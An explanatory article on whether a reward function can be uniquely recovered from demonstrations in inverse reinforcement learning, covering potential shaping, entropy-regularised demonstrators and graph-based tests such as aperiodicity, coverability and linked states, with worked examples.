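# Can reward identifiability be checked from demonstrations in inverse reinforcement learning?

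## Why can many rewards explain the same behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. The reward function gives a numerical score to each situation and action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by observing optimal control, and to economists of the 1970s who wanted to determine utility functions from observations. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its first formal treatment in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They noted that a large set of rewards may make the observed behaviour optimal, which they called degeneracy, and proposed heuristics for choosing one reward from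 the set.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a wrong reward is acceptable for imitating an agent if it helps the imitation, but not for learning the agent's real preferences. Ambiguity also matters for predicting behaviour under new conditions. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a pattern fitted to old behaviour predicts new behaviour poorly. The same ambiguity arises when inferring a large language model's objective from its outputs, and *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) proposes measuring it as the first stage of an audit.

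### The model and the perfect demonstrator

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. At each step, an agent in state s picks an action a, collects a reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s' with probability T(s'|s,a), where T is the transition law. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor with 0 ≤ γ < 1; some versions instead stop after a fixed number of steps, the horizon. A policy π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies r and an algorithm looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward. In the inverse problem, the observer has a demonstrator's policy, or samples from it, but does not know r. Many papers call the demonstrator an "expert".

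A perfect demonstrator only takes actions that maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards. A constant reward explains any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. Excluding constant rewards does not help much, since a reward of one for whatever the demonstrator does in each state, and zero for everything else, also fits. Cao and colleagues let the reward for the observed action be any positive number, chosen separately in each state. Many rewards do still explain the behaviour, but not every such choice works when future rewards matter. For example, if the demonstrator always stays put, and staying put earns 1 in one state and 100 in another, a perfect agent in the first state will give up a reward of 1 to reach the second.

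A perfect demonstrator's choices show only that the chosen action is at least as good as the alternatives, not how much better it is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises the rewards that remain possible. If the demonstrator gives every optimal action some probability, a reward is compatible with that policy exactly when there is a function Ψ on states for which r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) Ψ(s') equals Ψ(s) for the optimal actions and is less than Ψ(s) for all others. The difference can be any positive size, so the reward for a rejected action can be arbitrarily low.

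### A demonstrator who sometimes errs

Cao and colleagues get a sharper answer by changing the demonstrator. Their agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus is λ times the entropy of the policy in the current state, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), a quantity that is zero when the agent always does the same thing and largest when all actions are equally likely. The weight λ > 0 is the temperature. For this entropy-regularised demonstrator, let V(s) be the best attainable total, bonuses included, from state s onwards, and let Q(s,a) be the total from taking action a first:

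Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s')

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. The optimal policy is then

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ),

where the sum runs over all actions b available in s. Every action has a positive probability, and better actions have higher ones. At λ = 1 the demonstrator takes an action whose Q is one unit higher about 2.7 times as often; at λ = 2 the ratio drops to about 1.6. As λ approaches zero the agent turns into the perfect maximiser.

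Econometricians derive the same formula from different assumptions. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent always picks the best option, but random shocks that only the agent sees change the value of each option at each moment. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that with shocks of a standard form (Gumbel-distributed, with mean zero and unit scale), the two models produce identical behaviour at λ = 1, so they cannot be distinguished using any record of states and actions. The results below therefore do not depend on assuming that people enjoy randomness.

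What the observer gains is a scale. Taking logarithms of the policy formula for two actions a and b in the same state gives

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = λ log(π(a|s) / π(b|s)).

If λ is known, choice frequencies determine the exact differences in Q between actions, whereas a perfect demonstrator's choices give only inequalities. But Q is the sum of an action's immediate reward and the future value of the resulting state, and the frequencies don't determine how much comes from each.

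### One free number for each state

The first theorem of Cao and colleagues turns this remark into an exact description. Fix a policy π that gives every action positive probability, and choose any function v on states whatsoever. Then the reward

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s') + v(s)

makes π the optimal policy of the entropy-regularised demonstrator, and v is the value function V that goes with it. No other reward gives that pair.

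The formula comes from taking logarithms of π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), writing out Q, and solving for r. Any choice of v works, which can be checked by substituting the reward into the equation for V. With v in place of V, Q(s,a) equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s), so the right-hand side becomes λ log Σ π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ). The probabilities sum to one, so this equals v(s), and v solves the equation. Because γ is below one, the solution is unique, so V = v and the policy formula returns π.

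Counting dimensions gives the same result. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. Because the policy's probabilities must sum to one in each state, it supplies k − 1 independent numbers per state, or n(k − 1) in all. That leaves n free numbers, one per state, which are the values v(s). In a grid world with 100 cells and four moves, a perfectly known policy determines 300 of the reward's 400 degrees of freedom and leaves 100 open. One of those 100 is harmless, because a v that is the same in every state only adds the same constant to every reward. No behaviour could reveal that constant and almost no application needs it, so researchers try to recover the reward only up to an added constant.

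The remaining freedom has a name from an older line of work. Designers of reinforcement learning systems often add extra rewards to guide a learner, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which additions leave the optimal policy alone. Their answer was potential shaping. Pick a function Φ on states, the potential, and change the reward to

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) Φ(s').

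Suppose we add Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) to the reward at each step, where Φ is any function of the state (the "potential"), s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Many authors write the two terms with opposite signs, which makes no difference because Φ is arbitrary. Over a long run, the −γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the discounted Φ(s′) from the next, leaving only the potential of the starting state. The addition therefore raises the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains the consequence using the policy formula, where an equal shift of all the scores in a state cancels out of the ratio and leaves the policy unchanged.

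Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the MDP, shaping and rescaling are the only reward changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. In a particular MDP, many other changes also leave a perfect demonstrator's behaviour optimal, because the optimality inequalities have slack. An entropy-regularised demonstrator removes that slack, so two rewards yield the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Kang credits this result to Cao and colleagues and to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for discrete choice in 2002. Skalse and colleagues find one more source of ambiguity when the reward can also depend on the next state, because the agent then responds only to the reward's average over next states. This ambiguity disappears for rewards of the form r(s,a).

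### A two-state example

In an MDP with two states and two actions, "stay" always keeps the agent where it is and "switch" always moves it to the other state. This example uses λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The demonstrator chooses each action half the time in both states, so the log-probability of each action is about −0.693. The table applies the theorem for two choices of v, with the value of state 1 written first.

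| State | Action | Next state | Reward A: v = (0, 0) | Reward B: v = (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | 1 | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| 1 | switch | 2 | −0.693 | 9.307 |
| 2 | stay | 2 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 2 | switch | 1 | −0.693 | −9.693 |

Reward A is constant, so the agent is indifferent and chooses each action with probability one half. Reward B produces the same behaviour, although it appears to strongly favour leaving state 1 and penalise going back. In state 1, staying gives a reward of 0.307 and leaves the agent in a state worth 10, which the discount reduces to 9, for a total of 9.307. Switching gives 9.307 immediately and leads to a state worth 0. In state 2, staying totals −0.693, and switching totals −9.693 + 9, which is also −0.693. Because the totals are equal in each state, the policy formula gives every action probability one half. B is A plus potential shaping with Φ =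 (10, 0).

If the environment is changed so that both actions in state 1 leave the agent in state 1, they lead to the same future and only their immediate rewards can separate them. Under A these rewards are equal, so the agent still chooses each action half the time. Under B the reward for "switch" is 9 higher than for "stay", so the agent chooses "switch" with probability e⁹/(1 + e⁹), or about 99.99 per cent. Behaviour in state 2 now differs too, although the transitions from that state haven't changed. Under B the agent can collect about 9.3 at every step in state 1, so from state 2 it accepts the 9.693 penalty for moving there almost every time, while under A it still moves only half the time.

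An observer who had recorded a million steps in the original environment would have no grounds for preferring either forecast. But in that environment, the agent does the same thing whether its reward is A or B. Skalse and colleagues state the general rule that ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the compatible rewards lead to the same result in that use.

### Two questions about data

A reward is identifiable if perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's policy would determine it, up to the added constant. Sample complexity is how much data an estimate needs to come within a given distance of its target with a given probability. More data makes an estimate more accurate, but it can't make a reward identifiable. In the example, the observed frequency of "stay" has a standard error of 0.05 after 100 visits to state 1 and 0.005 after 10,000 visits, but the gap between A and B doesn't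 change.

Statistical guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning can hold even when demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, for rewards linear in known features, the squared error of the estimated parameters shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. This error is weighted by the curvature of the loss function that the method minimises. The loss is flat in any direction where the reward can change without changing the policy, so errors in that direction add nothing to the weighted total. The guarantee can therefore hold even if the demonstrations reveal nothing about the potential. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) treats the ambiguity more explicitly. Under entropy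 regularisation, each reward has a unique optimal policy, but many rewards can share that policy. The paper therefore selects one canonical reward from the compatible class before analysing how fast an estimate converges to it.

Identifiability is a property of the model and the environment. The shaping term Φ(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) Φ(s') contains the transition law and the discount factor but not the demonstrator's policy, so the same reward changes are undetectable whatever the demonstrator does.

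The observer can therefore sometimes tell whether the reward is identifiable before seeing any choices. Suppose the observer already knows that the reward depends only on the state. Most shaping would break this restriction by making the reward depend on the action. Kang shows that a state-only reward is identifiable if and only if every Φ whose shaping term is the same for all actions in each state is constant. In the two-state example, stay and switch lead to different places, so the terms are equal only when Φ(1) = Φ(2), and the reward is identifiable. If the two actions led to the same place in both states, the terms would be equal for every Φ, and the reward would not be identifiable. This check uses γ and the transitions but no demonstrations. Other restrictions lead to other conditions, some of which are tests on the graph of possible transitions.

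The observer may not know the transitions, but can learn them from demonstrations. Cao and colleagues note that one long trajectory can be enough. The observer counts how often each next state follows each state and action, and the proportions converge to T, just as the proportions of actions in each state converge to π. This requires that the agent can get from every state to every other, so that an entropy-regularised demonstrator tries every action in every state infinitely often. A perfect demonstrator need not do so. The demonstrator's choices can also show that no reward of the assumed kind fits, which discredits the assumption, but they cannot make an ambiguous environment unambiguous. Some tests of identifiability require only knowing which transitions can happen, while others require their probabilities.

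## How do the graph tests decide whether a reward is identifiable?

In an endless discounted problem, potential shaping leaves the reward with one free number per state, whatever the transitions are. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies episodes that stop after a fixed number of decisions, with the same reward function at every step. It proves that in deterministic environments of this kind, the reward is often unique up to a constant, and that a graph of the possible transitions is enough to determine when it is.

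If the episode stops after N decisions, shaping adds the potential of the starting state and −γ^N Φ(s_N), where s_N is the final state. The second term makes some final states more rewarding than others, which affects the demonstrator's behaviour. Rewards A and B in the two-state example produce the same behaviour when the episode never ends, but different behaviour at the last decision of a finite episode, when only the immediate reward counts and B strongly favours "switch" in state 1.

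### Weak and strong identifiability

Kim and colleagues split the problem into two stages. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, and its total reward is R(τ) = Σ γ^t r(s_t,a_t). An environment is weakly identifiable if the demonstrator's behaviour determines these totals, up to a constant for each starting state. It is strongly identifiable if the behaviour determines the reward of every state-action pair, up to a single constant. Whether the totals determine the individual rewards depends on how varied the trajectories are.

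Weak identifiability comes easily when the environment is deterministic and every episode begins in the same state. Only the demonstrator's choices are then random, so the probability of a trajectory is the product of the choice probabilities along it. The expected sum of the entropy bonuses equals the entropy of the distribution over whole trajectories. The demonstrator in effect makes one big choice among trajectories, and the formula for a single decision carries over. At temperature 1,

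p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all feasible trajectories. Taking logarithms for two trajectories gives

log p(τ) − log p(τ') = R(τ) − R(τ').

If one trajectory is e times as common as another, its total reward is exactly 1 higher. This may not hold when transitions are random, because the agent then doesn't fully control which trajectory it follows.

The formula depends on a detail of the objective. Kim and colleagues discount the reward but not the entropy bonus, whereas Cao and colleagues discount both. If the bonus shrinks over time too, p(τ) is no longer proportional to exp(R(τ)) unless γ = 1. The observer can still recover the totals by giving later choices less weight. Writing π_t for the policy at step t and V_0 for the value at the start, and assuming no extra reward at the end, the policy formula gives

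Σ γ^t λ log π_t(a_t|s_t) = R(τ) − V_0(s_0).

The last term is the same for every trajectory from a given start, so the change preserves weak identifiability. The examples below use γ = 1, where the two conventions agree.

### From totals to single rewards

Kim and colleagues relate trajectory totals to individual rewards using a matrix with one row for each feasible trajectory and one column for each state-action pair. Each entry is the number of times the trajectory visits the pair. With γ = 1, multiplying this matrix by the list of unknown rewards gives the trajectory totals. If there is one starting state and the environment is weakly identifiable, it is strongly identifiable exactly when the rank of the matrix equals the number of state-action pairs. Even then, the rewards are determined only up to an added constant, because the observer knows the totals only relative to one another.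 All trajectories have the same number of decisions, so adding 1 to every reward raises every total equally.

Suppose an agent starts in state A and can go to B1 or B2, both of which lead straight back to A. Its reward is then changed by adding 5 for every action in A and subtracting 5 for every action in B1 or B2. In an episode with five decisions, every trajectory visits A three times and the B states twice, so its total reward rises by 15 − 10 = 5. The differences between trajectories stay the same, and so does the agent's behaviour. Longer episodes can't distinguish the two rewards either, because the agent is in A at every odd-numbered decision and in B1 or B2 at every even-numbered one, whatever it prefers.

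If the agent also has a "wait" action that keeps it in A, a trajectory that waits at all five decisions visits A five times, and the same change to the rewards raises its total by 25. A trajectory that never waits still gains only 5. The change would therefore make constant waiting e^20 times more common relative to a trajectory that never waits, and an observer with enough data would detect this.

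In fact, two decisions are enough to work out every reward in this environment. Let w be the reward for waiting, g1 and g2 the rewards for leaving towards B1 and B2, and b1 and b2 the rewards for coming back. The five possible trajectories have totals of

2w, w + g1, w + g2, g1 + b1 and g2 + b2.

Setting w to zero fixes the free constant. Comparing the frequency of "wait, then go to B1" with that of "wait, then wait" gives g1, and the same comparison for B2 gives g2. Once g1 and g2 are known, the frequencies of the two trajectories that leave at once and return give b1 and b2. Without the wait action, the only totals would be g1 + b1 and g2 + b2, so no amount of data would separate the four rewards.

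### The domain graph

The number of trajectories can grow exponentially with episode length, so writing out the whole matrix is rarely practical. Kim and colleagues replace it with a domain graph, which has one vertex for each state-action pair (s,a) and an edge from (s,a) to (s',a') whenever action a in state s can lead to s' and a' is available in s'. A walk along the edges is a feasible trajectory. The graph records which transitions are possible but not how probable they are.

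A graph is coverable if, from some initial vertex, the agent can reach every vertex in exactly the same number of moves, T₀. In the environment without waiting, the agent can reach all four vertices, but it can never reach A and a B state in the same number of moves, so the graph is not coverable. With the wait action, an agent that begins by waiting can be at any of the five vertices after two moves, so that graph is coverable.

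Their main theorem concerns strongly connected graphs, in which a path leads from every vertex to every other. The reward is strongly identifiable if the environment is weakly identifiable, its graph is coverable at T₀, and the horizon is at least 2T₀. If the graph is not coverable, the reward is not strongly identifiable at any horizon. They number decisions from zero, so a horizon of 2T₀ contains 2T₀ + 1 decisions.

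Comparing trajectories that differ only near the end shows where the factor of two comes from. Take two rewards that give the same differences between trajectory totals, and let Δ be the gap between them at each vertex. The total of Δ is then the same along every trajectory. The agent could be at any vertex after T₀ moves, and at every later step. Two trajectories that differ only in their last vertex therefore show that Δ is equal at all vertices that can directly follow a given one. Trajectories that split two moves before the end extend the equality to all vertices exactly two moves ahead, and the same argument continues backwards. Since the horizon is at least 2T₀, the agent could be back at the initial vertex with T₀ moves left. Every vertex is exactly T₀ moves ahead of the initial one, so Δ has the same value everywhere and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

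Kim and colleagues show that a strongly connected graph is coverable if and only if it is aperiodic, meaning that no number greater than one divides the length of every cycle. A cycle is a path that returns to its starting vertex. A graph that is coverable at T₀ is also coverable at T₀ + 1, so its initial vertex lies on cycles of both lengths. Consecutive numbers have no common divisor greater than one, so the graph is aperiodic. Conversely, in an aperiodic graph, an agent can combine cycles of different lengths to use up spare moves before heading for its destination. With cycles of length 2 and 3, for example, it can use up any number of moves greater than one.

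A strongly connected graph that is not aperiodic has a period p > 1. Its vertices fall into p groups, and the agent passes through the groups in a fixed rotation. Adding a different constant to the rewards in each group does not change the agent's behavior, because all trajectories from a given start visit each group at the same times. The change of +5 and −5 in the first example is a case with p = 2.

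Aperiodicity is a weak requirement. A strongly connected graph is aperiodic if it has even one state where some action leaves the agent in place, because that creates a cycle of length one. Kim and colleagues expect many physical environments to contain such a state, since an object at rest stays at rest if the agent exerts no force. They suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what mice value from their movements through a maze with cheese, traps and the scents of females should use a maze that lets the mouse stay still. This advice applies only if the mouse plans for the end of the trial, since the method depends on how behaviour changes as the end approaches.

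In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) tested how staying still affects identifiability on a five-by-five grid. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell or stays put. With 15 decisions per episode, the reward was strongly identifiable from any starting cell. When they removed the possibility of staying put, it no longer was, because every cycle in the graph then has an even length. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, every move takes the agent to a cell of the other colour, so it can return to its starting cell only after an even number of moves.

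### An example with cycles of length two and three

A graph can be aperiodic even if the agent must change state at every step. Cao and colleagues, who extended the analysis of Kim and colleagues, give an example with three states. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. The cycle A–B–A has length 2 and the cycle A–C–B–A has length 3, so the graph is aperiodic.

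Their method needs only the number of visits to each state, which makes the matrix smaller. Only a final reward follows the last decision, and they assume the observer knows it. The choice frequencies at that decision therefore give the differences between the rewards for the actions in each state. This works only if the agent could be in any state at the last decision, a property they call full access. One unknown number per state remains, and it has to be determined from the earlier decisions.

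For episodes with seven decisions that start in A, three trajectories are enough:

| States visited, in order | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, A, C, B, A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A, B, A, C, B, A, B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A, B, A, B, A, B, A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose someone adds a, b and c to the rewards in the three states. The change is undetectable only if it raises every trajectory's total reward by the same amount. For the trajectories that start A–C–B and A–B–A–C, this requires 3a + 2b + 2c = 3a + 3b + c, so b = c. With b substituted for c, comparing the trajectory that starts A–C–B with the one that never visits C gives 3a + 4b = 4a + 3b, so a = b. Only a change that adds the same amount to all three states is undetectable, so the matrix has full rank.

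Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this for deterministic environments. Suppose the starting state lies on two cycles whose lengths R and R' have no common divisor greater than one, and the agent can reach every state within d moves. Then d + RR' or more decisions are enough to identify the reward. The proof starts with a shortest path to each state. The visit counts of these paths are linearly independent, because each path ends in a state that no other path of the same or shorter length contains. The proof then adds copies of the two cycles to the front of the paths to make their lengths equal, and shows that the visit counts still have full rank.

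In the three-state example, d is 1 and the formula gives 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 decisions. If the starting state has a self-loop, d + 1 decisions are enough. This gives two for the environment with the wait action, which agrees with the calculation above. The formula can give more decisions than necessary. Five are enough in the three-state example, because the trajectories A–B–A–B–A, A–B–A–C–B and A–C–B–A–C have counts (3,2,0), (2,2,1) and (2,1,2), which also have full rank. The guarantee in Kim and colleagues' theorem starts even later, at eleven decisions, because the domain graph is coverable at T₀ = 5.

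### Running the tests

For a strongly connected graph, the test finds the period, which is the greatest common divisor of all the cycle lengths. The graph passes if the period is 1. Kim and colleagues use an algorithm that Eric Denardo published in 1977, which finds the period without listing the cycles. A standard way to do this is to search outwards from any vertex and label each vertex with the number of moves the search took to reach it. For every edge from a vertex labelled i to a vertex labelled j, one then computes i + 1 − j. The greatest common divisor of these numbers is the period.

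Cycle lengths have the same greatest common divisor whether the vertices are state-action pairs or just states, so small examples are easy to work out by hand using only the states. In the first example, A has label 0 and both B states have label 1. The edges out of A give 0 and the edges back to A give 2, so the period is 2. Adding the wait action creates an edge from A to itself, which gives 1 and reduces the period to 1. In the three-state example, A has label 0, while B and C have label 1. The edge from B to A gives 2 and the edge from C to B gives 1, so the period is again 1.

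The time and memory needed to find the period grow in proportion to the number of edges in the domain graph. A deterministic grid world with 100 cells and four moves has 400 state-action pairs, each followed by any of four others, so its graph has 1,600 edges and a computer finds the period almost instantly. Kim and colleagues prove that, given weak identifiability, a period of 1 means that the reward is strongly identifiable at every sufficiently long horizon, and any other period means that it is not strongly identifiable at any horizon.

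Many environments are not strongly connected, because some moves are irreversible. An aperiodic graph may then fail to be coverable, so Kim and colleagues test coverability directly. They write the transition probabilities between the vertices of the domain graph as a matrix M. The entry of M^k in row i and column j is positive exactly when the agent can get from vertex i to vertex j in k moves. They compute M to the power |V|², where |V| is the number of vertices, because a coverable graph is always covered after that many moves. If the row for an initial vertex has no zeros, the agent can get from that vertex to every vertex in exactly |V|² moves. Only the positions of the zeros matter, so one can replace the positive probabilities with ones.

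This takes more computation. With repeated squaring, the time grows as |V|³ log |V| and the memory as |V|². The grid world with 400 state-action pairs needs roughly 550 million basic operations, which is still manageable, but ten times as many pairs would need more than a thousand times as many operations.

If the graph is coverable and the environment is weakly identifiable, the reward is strongly identifiable at every sufficiently long horizon. But Kim and colleagues offer the matrix test only as a way to confirm identifiability, because coverability is necessary only when the graph is strongly connected. Suppose episodes can begin in either of two separate regions, and both lead into a third region from which there is no return. The environment fails the matrix test because no single start covers the whole graph, but the reward may still be identifiable. If each start covers its own region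 and the shared one, the observer can fix the rewards in each starting region relative to those in the shared region, and therefore relative to those in the other starting region.

When there is only one starting state, Cao and colleagues prove, without assuming strong connection, that the reward is identifiable only if the agent can reach every state in the same number of moves. Failing this test therefore shows that the reward is not identifiable. The simplest case of failure is when the agent leaves the starting state and never revisits it. Every trajectory then collects that state's reward exactly once, so adding a bonus for being there doesn't change the agent's preferences.

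Shehab and colleagues found ambiguity of this kind in two altered versions of their grid. In one, the agent could leave a strip of cells but not enter it. In the other, a wall forced an agent starting in the bottom left corner to climb the left-hand column before going anywhere else. The reward was not strongly identifiable when the agent started inside the strip or in that corner. The undetectable changes were to the rewards in the strip or along the column.

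### Rewards that depend only on the state

A different graph test, which does not require the episode to end, applies if the observer already knows that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. It comes from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), which describes a method called AIRL. AIRL trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's transitions from those of a learned policy, and extracts a reward from the classifier. Fu, Luo and Levine wanted a reward that would still produce the right behaviour after the environment changed, so they had to rule out shaping.

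Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one move from the same state. They are also linked if a chain of links connects them, so if state 1 is linked to state 2, and state 2 to state 3, then state 1 is linked to state 3. An environment meets the condition if all its states are linked. One can check this by putting each state's possible next states into a group, merging any groups that overlap, and seeing whether a single group containing every state remains.

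For the reward to stay state-only, the shaping term must be the same for every action in a state s. In a deterministic environment, each action leads to one next state, so Φ must be equal at all the states the agent can reach from s in one move. These states are directly linked. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses induction on chain length to show that Φ is also equal at states connected by a chain of such links. If a chain connects every pair of states, Φ is constant and the shaping only adds a constant to the reward.

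Fu and colleagues give the example of an environment where the agent can stay in any state and can reach every state from every other. Such an environment always passes. In the environment with A, B1 and B2, the two B states are linked through A, but no state leads both to A and to another state. Adding a wait action at A fixes this too.

The three-state environment of Cao and colleagues fails this test although it is aperiodic. B and C are linked through A, but only B leads to A, and B leads nowhere else. Adding 1 to the reward in A and subtracting γ from the reward in B leaves behaviour unchanged in an endless process. After the start, every visit to A comes directly after a visit to B, so the discounted bonus in A cancels the penalty in B. In an episode with a fixed end, the agent can finish in B and receive the penalty without the bonus. With γ = 1, the change raises the totals of the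 trajectories in the table by 1, 0 and 1. The second total stays the same because that trajectory ends in B.

For strongly connected deterministic environments, the linked-states condition is stricter than aperiodicity. If the graph has a period above one, all the next states of a given state belong to the same group in the rotation, so links never connect one group to another and the environment fails both tests. An observer who knows that the reward depends only on the state therefore needs a better-connected graph, though not a fixed ending.

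Cao and colleagues point out that the original condition does not precisely define the role of action choice. In an environment with only one action, random transitions could take the agent from any state to any other, and all states would be linked. But the demonstrator would have no choices to make, so its behaviour would provide no information about the reward. They restate the definition with explicit actions and call an environment that satisfies it reward-decomposable. The one-action environment still satisfies this definition, so they also require that either the transitions are deterministic or each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. They prove that, under this requirement, a state-only reward is identifiable if and only if all states are linked.

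With two actions and three possible next states, demonstrations may not identify the reward even if all the states are linked. Suppose that, from every state, one action always leads to state 1 and the other leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. All three states are linked, but adding 1 to the reward in state 2 and subtracting 1 from the reward in state 3 doesn't change the demonstrator's behaviour, because neither action makes one of those two states more likely than the other.

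If a single pair of probabilities changes, so that the uncertain action in state 1 leads to state 2 with probability 0.7 and to state 3 with probability 0.3, the graph stays the same but the reward becomes identifiable. An undetectable potential must now satisfy both Φ(1) = 0.5Φ(2) + 0.5Φ(3) and Φ(1) = 0.7Φ(2) + 0.3Φ(3), which forces all three values to be equal. So when there are fewer actions than next states, the graph alone can't always show whether the reward is identifiable, and the observer needs the probabilities. Randomly drawn probabilities would rarely produce the coincidence in the first version. This may be why Fu and colleagues could recover the true reward in small environments with random transitions, 16 states and only four actions.

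An algorithm may also fail to find a reward that is identifiable. For AIRL, Kang's conditions are a state-only reward, a suitably connected graph that the data cover, deterministic transitions and exact convergence of training. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity can return. The *Primer* adds that many environments are stochastic or lack the necessary links. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead considers a condition on the rank of a transition matrix, but calls it untestable in real-world settings because the dynamics are always unknown. That claim is too strong where an observer can estimate the probabilities by counting transitions, though the condition applies to the exact matrix rather than an estimate.

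## For which environments and demonstrators does a graph test's verdict hold?

Kim and colleagues need weak identifiability as well as the domain graph to conclude that behaviour determines the reward, and they prove weak identifiability only for deterministic transitions and a single starting state. They assume that the reward function stays the same throughout the episode, with no additional terminal reward. They also assume that the observer knows the horizon, the discount factor and the demonstrator's objective, which is entropy-regularised with a known temperature. An environment can pass the graph test even when any one of these assumptions is false.

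### Random transitions

Kim and colleagues give a counterexample in which every state is equally likely to come next, whatever the agent does. One state gives a reward of c + 10 and all the others give c. No action makes the better state more likely, so the agent pursues only the entropy bonus and chooses uniformly at random, just as it would if every state gave c. The two rewards give different totals for trajectories that visit the better state but not for the others, so the environment isn't even weakly identifiable. Yet its domain graph has an edge from every vertex to every vertex, so its period is 1 and the agent can reach any vertex in a single move.

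This doesn't contradict their theorem, which requires weak identifiability, but someone who calculated only the period would reach the wrong conclusion. Longer episodes don't make the reward identifiable. Any reward that depends only on the state produces the same uniform policy, so one number per state remains free, as in an infinite-horizon problem.

Kim and colleagues attribute the confusion to a common formula that sets the probability of a trajectory proportional to exp(R(τ)) times the probabilities of its transitions. With γ = 1, the formula implies that one extra visit to the better state makes a trajectory e^10, or about 22,000, times as common, but the agent has no way to cause that increase. They left open whether environments with random transitions are ever weakly identifiable.

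Cao and colleagues show that some are, and that in these the single rewards are identifiable too. They work backwards from the deadline. Suppose there are N decisions, numbered from 0 to N − 1, followed by a final reward g(s) that the observer knows. Write π_t for the policy at decision t and V_t for the value function. At the last decision, the policy formula gives

r(s,a) = V_{N−1}(s) + λ log π_{N−1}(a|s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) g(s').

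The only unknown on the right is V_{N−1}(s), one number per state. At earlier decisions,

V_t(s) = r(s,a) − λ log π_t(a|s) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V_{t+1}(s').

The equation holds for every action a, so the observer can pick any plan of actions and apply the equation repeatedly from the first decision to the last. This gives V_0 at the starting state as a known number plus a weighted sum of the unknowns. The weight on each state is the expected number of decisions the agent would make there if it followed the plan, with later decisions discounted. Each plan gives an equation with the same V_0 on the left.

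An environment with n states has full action-rank if the matrix of these weights, with one row per plan and one column per state, has rank n. With deterministic transitions and γ = 1, the weights are the visit counts used in the three-state example above. An environment has full access if the agent could be in any state at the last decision. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable if the environment has both properties. If it has full access but not full action-rank, the reward remains ambiguous.

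Full access depends only on which transitions are possible, but full action-rank also depends on their probabilities. The two three-state environments described earlier have the same graph but different ranks. Here, "safe" means the action that always leads to state 1, and "gamble" means the uncertain one. The table gives the expected number of decisions in states 1, 2 and 3 for episodes of three decisions that start in state 1, with γ = 1. The third decision affects only the final state, so it doesn't change these counts.

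| First two actions | Equal probabilities | 0.7 and 0.3 from state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| safe, safe | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| safe, gamble | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 0.7, 0.3 |
| gamble, safe | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 0.7, 0.3 |
| gamble, gamble | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1.2, 0.8 |

With equal probabilities, states 2 and 3 always have the same weight, so the rank stays at 2 no matter how long the episode is. With unequal probabilities, the rank is 3 and three decisions are enough to identify the reward.

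The observer doesn't need to go through the plans if each state has as many independent actions as it has possible next states, a condition Cao and colleagues also use for state-only rewards. Their results for deterministic environments then carry over, including the number of decisions that is sufficient. For example, if one action leads left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and another does the reverse, then 1.125 times the first set of probabilities minus 0.125 times the second gives 1 for left and 0 for right. The rank depends only on such linear combinations, so the two unreliable actions are as informative as two reliable ones.

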